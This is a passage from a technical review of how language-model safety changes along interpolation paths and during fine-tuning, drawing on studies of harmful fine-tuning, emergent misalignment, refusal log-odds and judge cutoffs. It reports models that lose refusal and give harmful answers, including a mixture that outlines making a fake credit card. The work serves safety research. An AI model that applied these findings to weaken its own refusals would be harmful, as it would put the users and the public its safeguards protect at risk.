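Suppose a model has two weights, x and y, both 0 in the aligned model. Performance on the new task depends only on x, refusal depends only on y, and the model becomes unsafe once y exceeds 0.3. Fine-tuning moves the model to (1, 1) along the curve y = x². When x reaches 0.5 during training, the model is at (0.5, 0.25) and still safe. The mixture at α = 0.5, halfway along the straight line, is at (0.5, 0.5). It performs the new task equally well but is unsafe.

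To show a run on a plot of the line, researchers can project each checkpoint, which means moving it to the nearest point on the line. For an aligned model θ₀, a checkpoint θ_t and a fine-tuned model θ_T, that point is at

α_t = (θ_t − θ₀) · (θ_T − θ₀) / ‖θ_T − θ₀‖².

The checkpoint (0.5, 0.25) projects onto the straight line at α_t = 0.75/2 = 0.375. The mixture at that point, (0.375, 0.375), is unsafe, although the checkpoint itself is safe. The two are about 0.18 apart, a distance that projection ignores. This distance can be much larger. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) both project to α = 0.5, though one is perfectly safe and the other is as unsafe as the fine-tuned model.

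Peng and colleagues used this projection to place the five checkpoints of their harmful fine-tuning run on their landscape plot. They considered principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most, but judged it too computationally demanding with seven billion weights per checkpoint. The plot shows ASRs for models on the plane, so a checkpoint that lies off the plane could be safer or less safe than the model at its dot.

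Reporting the sideways distance along with α_t would settle this. If the distance is small, the checkpoint and the mixture are nearly the same model. Principal component analysis also takes less computation than it might seem to, because for five checkpoints it can start from the 25 dot products between them.

### How training could curve towards unsafe weights

Springer and colleagues use the curve of the training path to explain why harmless fine-tuning reduces safety. They measure alignment as the average log-probability that the model gives to ideal answers. Near the aligned model, a change Δθ lowers this by about

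½ Δθᵀ F Δθ,

where F, the Fisher information matrix, records how strongly the model's output probabilities respond to movement in each direction.

The theory makes three assumptions, together called the Alignment Instability Condition. First, F is large in only a few directions. Second, the gradient of the new task, g, starts with almost no component in those directions, so the first updates do little harm. Third, the gradient turns towards those directions as the model moves.

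If training takes very small steps, the change in the weights after a short time t is approximately

−t g + ½ t² H g,

where H contains the second derivatives of the fine-tuning loss and so gives the rate at which the gradient changes as the model moves. The term −t g is a straight path in the direction of the first update. The other term bends the path, and Hg can have a large component in the sensitive directions even if g has none. Movement in those directions then grows as t². Safety loss grows as the square of that movement, or as t⁴, so doubling the training time multiplies the loss by 16.

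With harmful training data, g itself is likely to have a substantial component in the sensitive directions, in which case movement in those directions grows in proportion to t and safety loss grows as t², with no slow start. Springer and colleagues suggest that the safety failures others have described as sudden follow smooth fourth-power curves, which stay nearly flat at first.

The curve y = x² in the two-weight example bends this way. In the table, the safety loss is y², and x is assumed to grow at a constant rate during training.

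| Fraction of the run or of the line | Safety loss in training, % of final | Safety loss on the line, % of final |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.4 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 25 |
| 0.75 | 32 | 56 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 |

Along the straight line, movement in the sensitive directions is proportional to α, so safety loss is proportional to α². This holds for any fine-tuned model close enough to the aligned one for the formula with F to apply, regardless of how its training path curved. The fourth-power law could therefore hold during training without applying to interpolation.

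In the example, the mixture has lost more safety than the checkpoint at the same level of task learning, because the line cuts across the inside of the curve. This suggests a test. If the theory is right, stopping a harmless fine-tuning run early should preserve more safety than averaging its final model with the aligned one, at the same task score.

### Gaps in the curvature theory

The proof assumes that the aligned model gives every ideal answer exactly the right probability, though an appendix replaces this with a weaker condition. The proof also treats training as plain gradient descent in continuous time. Many real runs use AdamW, an optimiser that rescales the gradient separately for each weight and so follows a different path.

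A more serious problem is the size of the error term. Springer and colleagues combine their results into a lower bound on safety loss, which is a term proportional to t⁴ minus an error of order t³. For small t, the error is larger than the first term. At t = 0.1, for example, t³ is ten times t⁴. As printed, the bound therefore doesn't rule out zero loss in early training, the period it is meant to describe.

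The law may be repairable. The safety loss here is a KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions that can't be negative. If the t² term is exactly zero, the t³ term must be zero too, because otherwise it would make the loss negative on one side of the aligned model. The lowest power that can appear is then t⁴, but this doesn't prove that the t⁴ term is as large as the paper claims.

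The experiments test other parts of the theory. To check whether sensitivity is confined to a few directions, Springer and colleagues calculated gradients on 100 safe responses from BeaverTails, a dataset of safe and unsafe answers. They compressed each gradient to 4,096 numbers and found that a few directions dominated the resulting matrix. But if each response contributes one gradient, the matrix can have at most 100 non-zero eigenvalues out of 4,096, so some of the concentration would appear even if sensitivity were widely spread.

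They then fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B on seven datasets and calculated an overlap score, ΔWᵀ F ΔW, from each final weight change ΔW. A judge model graded harmfulness from 1 to 5. Full fine-tuning on 100 maths problems raised Qwen's grade from 1.24 to 3.42, but Llama's only from 1.11 to 1.38. Training on risky financial advice raised both to about 3.8. The overlap score mostly separated the harmless datasets from the damaging ones after full fine-tuning. It did not clearly separate them for LoRA adapters, or for a set of 100 ordinary instructions that other researchers had selected because training on them causes damage.

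The overlap score uses only the total change between the two endpoints. It also predicts a loss proportional to α² on the straight line, so these experiments are better evidence about interpolation than about the curve of the training path. Springer and colleagues did not measure how safety changes during training or calculate Hg, which they consider too computationally demanding. But comparing the gradients before and after a small step along g approximates Hg with only two gradient calculations, so a direct test seems feasible for models of this size.

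### Drift in a danger direction

In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how a model's position in weight space and its safety change together during training. They fine-tuned aligned models on 3,000 unsafe examples from BeaverTails, and separately on 3,000 from Aegis, a similar dataset, and used each resulting weight difference as a danger direction. Preference training on safety data gave them a safety direction. They then trained the aligned models on harmless instructions with LoRA and projected each checkpoint's total weight change onto these directions.

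The main run trained Qwen3-8B for ten passes over 5,000 examples from Dolly, or about 6,250 steps. A reward model scored the safety of Qwen's answers to harmful questions, with higher scores for safer answers. Early in the run, the projection onto the danger directions rose from 0 to about 6, while the safety score fell only from 5 to 4. This projection then rose more slowly, but the score fell below 1. The projection onto the safety direction stayed near zero, so the model did not become less safe by moving backwards along that direction.

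Movement towards danger increased in all six combinations of three models and two datasets. Five of them showed the slow decline followed by a collapse, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained on Alpaca declined more evenly. For Qwen3-8B, increasing the Alpaca data from 3,000 to 50,000 examples raised the final projection onto the BeaverTails danger direction from about 8 to 12 and lowered the safety score from 3.8 to −0.3.

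Wang and colleagues interpret the two phases as a model crossing a safety basin and then leaving it. The projection alone can't establish this, because it doesn't measure sideways movement. If the danger projection hardly changes while safety collapses, the model may have reached a steep edge of the basin, or it may be moving in a harmful direction that the projection doesn't capture.

The danger directions may also include changes that supervised fine-tuning makes to these models on any data, which could account for some of the shared movement. These directions came from supervised fine-tuning with the same adapter settings and learning rate as the harmless runs, while the safety direction came from a different training method. Projecting onto a direction from training on safe answers to the same prompts would show how much of the shared movement has this cause.

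Another experiment suggests the directions do carry information about safety. Wang and colleagues scored every training example by how much more its update pointed towards danger than towards safety. They sampled five groups of 1,000 Dolly examples, from the highest scores to the lowest, and trained a separate copy of Qwen3-8B on each. With the BeaverTails direction, ASR was 71.3% for the highest-scoring group and 2.6% for the lowest. All five copies had the same kind of training, so the training method can't explain the difference.

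They also tested straight lines to check that their directions worked. A line in a danger direction is an ordinary interpolation sweep from the aligned model to a harmfully fine-tuned copy. Safety fell consistently as α increased in all three models. On the line from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to a copy with extra safety training, the slope of the safety score was 1.5 points per unit of α at α = 0.2, 2.7 at 0.4 and 2.0 at 0.6. The score changed by only about half a point on the steepest stretch, between α = 0.3 and 0.5, so it changed faster in the middle of the line but did not jump.

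These lines end at different models from those the harmless runs produce, so the comparison does not establish that training collapses where interpolation does not. A sweep from the aligned Qwen3-8B to the final Dolly model is still missing, and it would need no further training because the checkpoints are already saved.

### The timing of emergent misalignment

Some researchers describe the onset of emergent misalignment as a phase transition, a term from physics for an abrupt change of state under slowly changing conditions. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) looked for the onset by fine-tuning 12 open models on code with hidden security flaws. They compared each with a copy trained on secure code. Both versions completed 240 unfinished sentences, and a judge model scored the completions from 0 to 10 for alignment.

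Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became broadly misaligned with both random seeds. In one DeepSeek run, alignment stayed close to that of the secure-code copy up to step 8 of 40 and then fell sharply. By step 8, the model had already gained 93% of its skill at writing insecure code, which was also the average across the seven runs that produced emergent misalignment. Misalignment therefore came after most of the task had been learned, although in the DeepSeek run it began only a fifth of the way through training.

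These onset times are approximate. Schreiber and Goldstein took the last checkpoint without a statistically significant difference as the last safe one, so a small, steady rise would go undetected for a while. Onset also varies with the random seed. The last safe checkpoint for Qwen3-235B was step 24 with one seed and step 12 with the other.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, plotted misalignment against training loss instead of steps and found a more gradual pattern. In most cases, misalignment rose by a similar amount each time the loss halved, which is a logarithmic relationship. Misalignment could still surge late in training, because once a model has nearly learned its task, a small further drop in loss can be a large percentage drop.

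Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the training path matters by training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, some of which repeatedly raised and lowered the rate. They looked for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and better alignment than the other. The largest such advantage was small and shrank as they used more test samples, as a chance difference would. How well a model had learned the bad advice affected its alignment much more than the schedule did. This result concerns the behavior that runs end up with, and models that behave alike can still have different weights and form different mixtures with the aligned model.

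The order in which behaviours appear may carry over to interpolation better than their timing does. *Emergent Misalignment*, which tested every checkpoint of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, found that medical fine-tuning increased hallucination 18 to 22 checkpoints before malicious answers appeared. With maths data, hallucination rose but malicious behaviour did not follow. On the straight line, Farn and colleagues' averaged medical models kept the task gain but lost most of the added harmfulness, so the task gain appeared before most of the harm. Scoring hallucination and malice separately along the line could show whether they appear in the same order there.

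Jumps between individual steps need careful interpretation because they can come from converting a model's scores into probabilities, as Prakash and Dontabhaktuni found for near-synonyms in *Phantom Transitions in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026).

### Repeated misalignment and realignment

*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) challenges the idea of a robust transition. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe answers to the same questions, and then on the risky advice again. Other runs went from safe to risky to safe. The 
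data contained 6,000 question pairs, and the researchers ran the cycles with both a rank-1 and a rank-32 adapter. They asked the checkpoints eight harmless questions, 50 times each, and counted the coherent answers that a judge model rated as badly misaligned.

Training on risky advice quickly misaligned the model. Training on safe advice then removed most of the misalignment within five steps, or 40 examples, and a second round of risky advice did not bring it back. However, the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and once Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, they could misalign the realigned model again.

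The paper's abstract describes this as rapid realignment largely disappearing, while its results section describes realignment soon after answer lengths were matched, followed by renewed misalignment. These accounts differ slightly, but in both, the lasting protection was an effect of the data. Interpolation would not remove that effect, because a weight difference contains everything the model learned from the data, including answer length. A sweep between the misaligned and realigned models could change both length and harmfulness, and a judge might respond to either.

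The five-step recovery would be a good place to test linear interpolation, because the checkpoints before and after it are probably close together in weight space but behave very differently. Interpolating between them would show whether behavior changes gradually over that short distance. The results might not be very informative about refusal, however. Rao and colleagues found no strong effect on StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful requests, even though their models gave harmful answers to harmless questions.

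They also looked for a physical sign of the transition in the adapter. Earlier experiments had linked the start of misalignment to a sharp turn in the path of its weights. If v_t is an adapter vector at step t, the measure of turning is the cosine between

v_{t−5} − v_t and v_{t+5} − v_t.

On a straight path these differences point in opposite directions and the cosine is −1. A right-angled turn gives 0, and a complete reversal gives 1. The rank-1 adapter's cosine spiked near step 200 of the first risky phase, but nothing similar happened in the later phases, and Rao and colleagues found no match between the spike and the misalignment rate. They measured the rotation in a rank-1 run, but the misalignment curve they cite comes from a rank-32 run, so this comparison is weaker than one within a single run. The later phases are better evidence because the cosine rose and fell repeatedly whether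 the model was becoming more or less aligned.

The cosine is −1 everywhere on a straight line, so a sharp turn can occur only in the training run. Even if turning were reliably linked to misalignment, that link could not be used to locate a switch on the interpolation path.

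## Why a gradual change in probabilities can appear as a sudden switch

ASR counts each response as a success or a failure, but the probabilities behind a response can change smoothly over a long stretch of the interpolation path before the response changes. A calculation for the first word of one answer shows how this produces a sudden switch and how combining many such switches can produce a gradual curve.

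### One prompt along the path

At each step, a language model gives every token (a word or part of a word) a score called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

Suppose only two first words are plausible after a harmful request, "Sure" for compliance and "Sorry" for refusal. Dividing one probability by the other cancels the sum, so the log-odds of complying are the difference between two logits:

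ℓ = log(p_comply / p_refuse) = z_comply − z_refuse.

Write Δ for the weight difference and J for the Jacobian, the table of rates at which each logit changes with each weight. To first order in the weight change,

z(θ_aligned + αΔ) ≈ z(θ_aligned) + αJΔ.

Each logit then changes linearly with α, and so does the difference between two of them:

ℓ(α) ≈ ℓ(0) + kα,

where k is the entry of JΔ for "Sure" minus the entry for "Sorry". The probability of complying is 1/(1 + exp(−ℓ)), which follows an S-curve. If the log-odds are −6 for the aligned model and +6 for the fine-tuned one, k is 12 and the path looks like this.

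| α | Log-odds of complying | Probability of complying | Most likely first word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0.25% | Sorry |
| 0.25 | −3 | 4.7% | Sorry |
| 0.4 | −1.2 | 23% | Sorry |
| 0.5 | 0 | 50% | tie |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 77% | Sure |
| 0.75 | 3 | 95% | Sure |
| 1 | 6 | 99.75% | Sure |

Adding a fixed amount to the log-odds multiplies the odds, here by 3.3 for every 0.1 of α. *Weightless Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses this to imitate training. It calculates the shift in logits that a weight update would cause and adds it while the model generates text, without changing the weights.

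Many evaluations use greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token. With this method, the response in the example switches from refusal to compliance at α = 0.5, the prompt's crossing point. A tester using it at α = 0.25 sees the same refusal as at α = 0, although the probability of complying is already 19 times higher. Sampling 100 responses at α = 0.25 would produce about five that start with "Sure".

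Developers can divide the logits by a number called the temperature before sampling. At a temperature of 1, the probability of complying rises from 10% to 90% over 37% of the path. At 0.1, the same rise takes less than 4% of the path. Two teams that test the same mixtures on the same prompt at different temperatures could therefore disagree about whether the change is gradual.

### From one prompt to a benchmark

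A prompt's crossing point is −ℓ(0)/k, the aligned model's margin of refusal divided by the rate at which that margin shrinks along the path. With k = 12, a prompt with ℓ(0) = −3 crosses at α = 0.25, and one with ℓ(0) = −9 crosses at α = 0.75. With greedy decoding, the ASR at a given α is the share of prompts whose crossing points are at or below α.

The table compares two imaginary benchmarks. In both, the crossing points follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.5, but the standard deviation is 0.05 in one and 0.25 in the other.

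| α | ASR, spread of 0.05 | ASR, spread of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0% | 2.3% |
| 0.25 | 0.0% | 15.9% |
| 0.4 | 2.3% | 34.5% |
| 0.5 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 0.6 | 97.7% | 65.5% |
| 0.75 | 100.0% | 84.1% |
| 1 | 100.0% | 97.7% |

The attack success rate (ASR) changes sharply on the narrow benchmark and gradually on the wide one, even though each response switches abruptly in both. The shape of an ASR curve therefore depends heavily on how similar the prompts are.

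Sampling reduces this contrast. At a temperature of 1, if every prompt has k = 12, each prompt's S-curve has a standard deviation of 0.15. The variances of independent spreads add, so the overall standard deviation is 0.16 for the narrow benchmark and 0.29 for the wide one. This makes the narrow benchmark's cliff three times as wide but barely changes the wide one's slope.

The frequency of the end-of-thinking marker in Wu and colleagues' mixtures of Qwen3-4B models is consistent with this explanation. The marker appeared in 1.4% of responses at α = 0.4 and 59.6% at α = 0.5. If the crossing points follow a bell curve, those two figures imply a mean of 0.49 and a standard deviation of 0.04. The curve then predicts 99.6% at α = 0.6, where the measured figure was 100.0%. This is a weak test because two of the three points were used to fit the curve, and it can't separate the spread of the crossing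 points from the effect of sampling.

### How straight the line is

The calculation assumes that logits change linearly with the weights, which is exact only in special cases. *Curvature-Guided LoRA* (2026) uses the same approximation and notes that it holds throughout training for infinitely wide networks under certain conditions. For a finite network, Chen and colleagues give a bound on the error,

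error ≤ (β/2) ‖Δθ‖²,

where Δθ is the change in the weights and β limits how fast the gradient can change. The bound at α = 0.5 is a quarter of the bound at α = 1, and a path twice as long has a bound four times as large. A short path isn't automatically a straight one, though, because β could be very large in the directions that affect refusal.

In experiments, the approximation works fairly well for moderate changes. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) added random noise to the weights of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model, and used the Jacobian to predict the new logits on Countdown, a number puzzle. The prediction reproduced 89.7% of the cases in which noise changed the top-ranked token. Both the prediction and the noisy model followed the original model's answer word for word, so the test does not measure errors that build up when a changed word leads to a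 different sentence.

For 100 factual statements, *Dynamics Reveals Structure* (2026) moved the weights of one layer of Qwen3-4B-Instruct along a gradient. The first-order prediction matched the change in the target logit for small and moderate steps but failed for very large ones. *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (2026) reported a first-order error below 0.01 on two tasks for DeepSeek-LLM-7B after fine-tuning.

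Probabilities can also change steadily over a training run. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) tracked the log-probabilities of individual tokens in fixed reasoning texts while a model trained on problems with checkable answers. A straight line typically explained about 80% of the variation in a token's log-probability, and more for the tokens that changed most. The paper measured change over training steps rather than over α.

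None of these experiments measured how the log-odds of refusal change along the path from an aligned model to a harmful copy. This would require only the first-token logits for each prompt at each α, and it would show whether a sudden change in ASR comes from log-odds that change almost linearly with α or from a real bend in them.

### A third kind of answer in the middle

Researchers have studied a similar curve in activation steering, which adds a vector to a model's internal signals without changing its weights. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) derives a formula in which the log-odds of one concept over another change linearly with the size of the added vector. The derivation assumes that the model represents concepts as nearly perpendicular directions.

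*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) found that the probability of the target concept usually followed an S-curve as the steering vector grew, in models from a few million to several billion parameters. The probability of an individual token could instead rise and then fall.

Logits that change linearly can produce such a bump when there are three options. If "Sorry" has a logit of 12(1 − α), "Sure" has a logit of 12α, and a noncommittal opening such as "Well" has a constant logit of 8, then "Well" is the most likely first word between α = 1/3 and α = 2/3, with a probability of 79% at the midpoint. The most likely first word therefore changes twice along the path instead of once, and ASR in the middle depends on how the judge classifies what follows "Well".

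The two-word model is also only approximate when several words can begin a refusal. Even if each word's logit is linear in α, their combined log-odds are not exactly linear, because different words account for most of the combined probability at different points on the path.

### Mixing outputs instead of weights

Averaging the logits of two models, instead of their weights, makes the straight line exact. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, show that this can also imitate retraining. They start from the usual goal of preference training, which is to maximise a reward r minus β times the KL divergence from a reference model. The reference is typically the model before preference training, and β sets the penalty for leaving it. The ideal solution gives an answer y to a prompt x the probability

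π_aligned(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The ratio of the two models' probabilities therefore reveals the reward, apart from a constant for each prompt. With the reward known, one can calculate the ideal solution for any other penalty. In the notation used here, with the aligned model at α = 0 and the reference at α = 1,

π_α(y|x) ∝ π_aligned(y|x)^(1−α) π_ref(y|x)^α

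is the model that training with a penalty of β/(1−α) would have produced. At α = 0.5 the penalty is twice the original, and at α = −1 it is half. Taking logarithms shows that the log-odds between any two answers are linear in α. (This differs from picking one of the two models at random for each request.)

The result holds only if training reached the ideal solution. It also applies to whole answers, and no one can add up the probabilities of every possible answer. Liu and colleagues therefore mix the models one token at a time:

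next-token probabilities = softmax[(1 − α) h_aligned + α h_ref],

where h stands for each model's logits. This ignores what comes after the next token. The exact mixture favours openings after which the two models agree about how to continue, because an answer needs a reasonable probability under both of them. Suppose two openings are tied on their own merits, and the continuations multiply the weight of one by 1 and of the other by 0.5. The exact mixture then chooses between them with odds of 2 to 1, while the token-by-token version treats them equally.

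The approximation worked well in summarisation tests, where Liu and colleagues compared it with models retrained at several penalties. A judge model chose summaries from the approximation and from the retrained models over a common baseline about equally often, even at some negative values of α. However, at negative α, the two differed increasingly in how often they gave higher probability to the summaries people preferred.

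An example from the chat model Zephyr-7B also shows that a mixture can partly refuse and partly comply. When asked how to make a fake credit card, the reference model gave steps and the aligned model warned against it. At α = 0.83, the mixture's response stated that it did not condone crime, then gave a general overview. At α = −9, the warning began to lose coherence.

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *Adding Alignment Control to Language Models*, trained a single extra layer for alignment and mixed the logits produced with and without it. For Llama-3.1-8B, the win rate on Arena-Hard, a test of answer quality, was 3.6% without the layer, 24.4% with it, and 14.0% halfway between, exactly the average of the two. All the answers came from greedy decoding, so this steady change is what one would expect if different questions have widely spread crossing points. Other scores changed less steadily;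 on the second turn of conversations, Qwen2.5-7B scored 7.01 without the layer, 7.53 halfway and 6.70 with the full layer.

Averaging weights runs only one model, which halves the computation, but the result differs from averaging logits as soon as the logits curve. To second order, the difference for one logit is

z(θ(α)) − [(1 − α) z(θ_aligned) + α z(θ_tuned)] ≈ −½ α(1 − α) ΔᵀHΔ,

where H contains the logit's second derivatives with respect to the weights. In the two-weight toy network from the first section, ΔᵀHΔ is 8, so the formula gives −1 at the midpoint. That matches the table there, in which the mixed model's output was 0 and the average of the two outputs was 1. If those outputs were log-odds, the averaged weights would put the crossing point at 0.5, while the averaged outputs would put it at 1/3.

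Liu and colleagues tested averaging the weights and averaging the logits on Zephyr-7B. Averaging the weights worked but gave lower scores for answer quality. They did not compare refusal rates. An ordinary harmful fine-tune also lacks the link to retraining, because its training usually has no penalty for moving away from the aligned model. Averaging the logits would still give a useful comparison curve. Wherever the ASR of the averaged weights differs from that curve, the difference must come from curvature in the network.

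### Smooth likelihoods and flat scores

Measurements by Chen and colleagues support the idea that the scoring method creates much of the flatness. They added random noise to Qwen2.5-7B and scored the same model in two ways. Log-likelihood scores changed smoothly with the amount of noise, while scoring its written answers as right or wrong produced a basin.

Their published scores show that even right-or-wrong scoring doesn't always produce a sudden switch. Accuracy on coding tasks fell from 0.88 without noise to 0.74 at a step size of 0.004, 0.45 at 0.005, 0.11 at 0.0055 and zero at 0.006. The answers seem to have different crossing points, with a few failing early and most of the rest failing close together. Safety stayed at 1 up to a step size of 0.001.

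Chen and colleagues nevertheless argue that basins are more than a by-product of thresholds. They asked Qwen2.5-7B and nine copies with random noise in their weights for a strategy to hack a government database. They used greedy decoding, so any difference came from the noise. The wording varied, but every copy refused. The researchers call this "semantic stability" and conclude that the basin can't merely be a region where the most likely tokens stay the same.

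The experiment rules out the simplest threshold explanation, in which the noise is too small to change any token, but not one in which some tokens have wider margins than others. All the printed refusals, from the original and five noisy copies, begin "I'm sorry, but I can't assist", so the words that decided between refusing and complying did not change. The differences come later, in choices such as "this would be illegal" or "it would be illegal", where two options were probably almost tied. A little noise can reverse a near-tie without changing a choice where one option is far ahead.

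One prompt is also very little evidence for a general property of basins. A more informative test would be to find prompts where noise changes the opening words and check whether the model still refuses. If it usually does, something beyond the margin at the start must be keeping the answer safe.

The same paper has two other findings that wide margins could explain. Basins are wider for easier tasks, and larger models have clear basins while Qwen2.5-0.5B has a smooth landscape. When a task is easy for a model, the right answer should have a larger margin over the alternatives. Chen and colleagues suggest that training settles into flatter regions on easy tasks and that large models have many equivalent solutions close together, but these findings don't favour their explanation over thresholds.

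### When the first word does not decide the answer

The two-word calculation is a poor fit for thinking models, also called reasoning models. *First Token Matters* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied two that DeepSeek had made by training versions of Llama and Qwen on the outputs of its R1 model. Most of their responses to harmful requests began with "Okay" or "Alright", even when they ended in refusal. The log-odds at the first word would therefore be of little use for predicting whether such a model refuses, since that has to be decided later in the response.

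The first token still strongly affects that decision. Yang and colleagues forced the models to begin their responses with a safety-related phrase of one to eight tokens and measured the attack success rate (ASR) on the StrongREJECT benchmark.

| Start of the response | ASR, Qwen-based 7B | ASR, Llama-based 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the model | 49.2% | 37.4% |
| One safety token | 20.1% | 4.5% |
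| Four safety tokens | 27.8% | 8.3% |
| Eight safety tokens | 24.6% | 10.5% |

One token removed most of the harmful answers, and longer phrases did not reliably do better. The researchers trained an artificial safety token and tested it in two positions. In the Llama-based model, the attack success rate (ASR) was 41.9% with the token before the user's request and 2.2% with it directly before the response.

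They also tracked a signal associated with refusal inside the models. While the reasoning models processed a harmful request, the signal was fairly similar to that in ordinary instruct models from the same families, but it dropped sharply at the first generated token. The drop was much smaller in the Qwen-based 7B model than in the Llama-based one, although the Qwen-based model had the higher attack success rate, so the size of the drop alone doesn't predict how unsafe a model is.

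If one opening token has this much influence, interpolation could switch many prompts from refusal to compliance at nearly the same α. A mixture that began opening every response with "Okay" would refuse less often across the whole benchmark. Nobody has tested this on an interpolation path, but forcing the opening word at each α would show how much of a sudden drop in refusals depends on that word.

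### Early changes that tests of answers miss

An exploratory experiment on emergent misalignment, which varied the training data instead of α, found that models' internal signals changed at much lower proportions of bad data than their answers did. The experimenter fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B on medical advice, of which 5%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% was bad. Internal drift was measured as the cosine distance between each model's layer-12 activations and those of a copy trained only on good advice. With 5% bad advice, the drift was already 28% of the drift at 100%, and with 10% it was 45%.

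Judge models flagged almost nothing at those doses. On a set of open-ended questions, they flagged a meaningful share of answers only when all the training advice was bad. An automated search for more revealing questions lowered the required share of bad advice to 50%. The search counted a question as successful at the lowest dose where two judges both scored the answer at least 10 points below the good-advice model's. Even in the best round, that dose averaged about 75%.

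This would be expected if the log-odds of a bad answer rise steadily but rarely pass zero until late. However, the activations may also have drifted for reasons unrelated to harm, such as differences in wording between the good and bad advice, or chance variation between training runs. A second model trained only on good advice with a different random seed would show how much drift is normal. The log-odds of bad answers to the test questions would be a better early measure than activation drift, because they relate directly to the behaviour.

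A 50% dose of bad data also differs from α = 0.5, because a model trained on that mixture may end up anywhere in weight space. However, Kangaslahti and Alvarez-Melis found that mixing data and mixing weights had similar effects on writing style.

### Cutoffs and incoherent answers

Scoring answers with a judge model can also add a threshold. Rao and colleagues raise this concern about emergent misalignment, citing earlier work by Schaeffer and colleagues in which abilities that had seemed to appear suddenly improved smoothly under continuous measures. They write that alignment has no smooth, calibrated measure, and their method has a sharp cutoff. A judge model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and an answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. If a change in the weights lowers typical alignment scores from 35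 to 25, the misalignment rate could jump from near zero to near 100%. Plotting the average score alongside the rate would show that the scores had shifted only modestly, even if they are imperfectly calibrated.

Incoherent answers are a different problem, because they belong in neither category. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen models on harmless tasks and tested them on 1,840 harmful requests. Some models were trained on tasks that needed only a letter or "true" or "false" as an answer, and these sometimes replied to harmful requests with a single character. Llama Guard 3, the classifier used for scoring, labelled many of these replies unsafe.

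Training on ARC, a multiple-choice science test, raised the rate of answers classified as harmful from 27.0% to 48.7% for Qwen-3-4B and from 6.8% to 35.8% for Qwen-3-8B. Vishnubhotla and colleagues attribute these large increases to loss of coherence, which would mean the rates overstate how much the training damaged the models' safety. Across the checkpoints of Qwen-3-4B, the harmfulness rate rose with perplexity, which they measured by using GPT-2 to score how predictable the text was.

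The results of a repair can be misleading in the same way. Safe LoRA reduced the rate for Qwen-3-4B from 48.7% to 4.5%, but some of that improvement could come from the model writing sentences again, which would give the classifier text it can judge.

Even when answers are coherent, different judges can produce conflicting curves. Vishnubhotla and colleagues scored models trained on general instructions for harmfulness and for compliance, meaning whether the model did what the request asked. Compliance was usually higher, since a model can respond to a dangerous request with harmless information. For Llama-3.2-1B, harmfulness fell between the first and fifth passes over the data while compliance rose overall. Scores across a sweep of α could likewise rise with one judge and fall with the other.

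They recommend reporting perplexity with every safety score. This would catch random characters but miss a model that repeats the same sentence, because repeated text is very predictable. A separate label for incoherent answers handles both cases. Suppose a mixture refuses 60 of 100 harmful requests, complies with 10 and answers 30 with nonsense. Counting every answer without a refusal phrase as a success would give an attack success rate (ASR) of 40%. Counting only real compliance gives 10%, or 14% of the coherent answers. If nonsense is common only in the middle of a path, matching refusal phrases would show a peak in harmfulness where the models are only incoherent.

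## What low-loss paths between models show about their behaviour

If the models in the middle of a path write nonsense, they will also predict ordinary text badly. Researchers can detect this without a judge by measuring the loss at each α. The loss is low when a model gives high probability to the right answers in a test set. Many experiments, mostly on image classifiers, have measured whether loss stays low on the line between two trained networks. Whether a flat loss curve shows that the models along it behave alike depends on how "flat" is defined and which data the loss is measured on.

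### Three baselines for a loss barrier

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, compare the worst point on the line with the average of the endpoints. For a loss L, the barrier is

B_average = max L(θ(α)) − ½ [L(θ(0)) + L(θ(1))],

where the maximum is over all α from 0 to 1. Two networks have linear mode connectivity if the barrier is about zero. In their experiments, Frankle and colleagues measured classification error at 30 evenly spaced values of α and ignored barriers below 2%.

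Their networks had been trained on the same task and had similar errors. For a safe and an unsafe model, the plain average is a poor baseline. Suppose L measures how badly a model predicts refusals to harmful requests, and is 0.2 for the aligned model and 2.2 for the harmful one. The maximum includes the endpoints, so it is at least 2.2, and the barrier is at least 1.0 whatever happens in between. A baseline that runs in a straight line from one endpoint's loss to the other's avoids this:

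B_line = max [L(θ(α)) − (1 − α) L(θ(0)) − α L(θ(1))].

*Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) credits this version to Entezari and colleagues. *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (Yang, Si and colleagues, 2026) instead measures how far the loss rises above the worse endpoint's loss. The table applies all three baselines to hypothetical paths with three tested points.

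| Loss at α = 0, 0.5 and 1 | Above the plain average | Above the straight line | Above the worse endpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 1.2, 2.2 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2, 2.1, 2.2 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 0.2, 2.6, 2.2 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0.4 |

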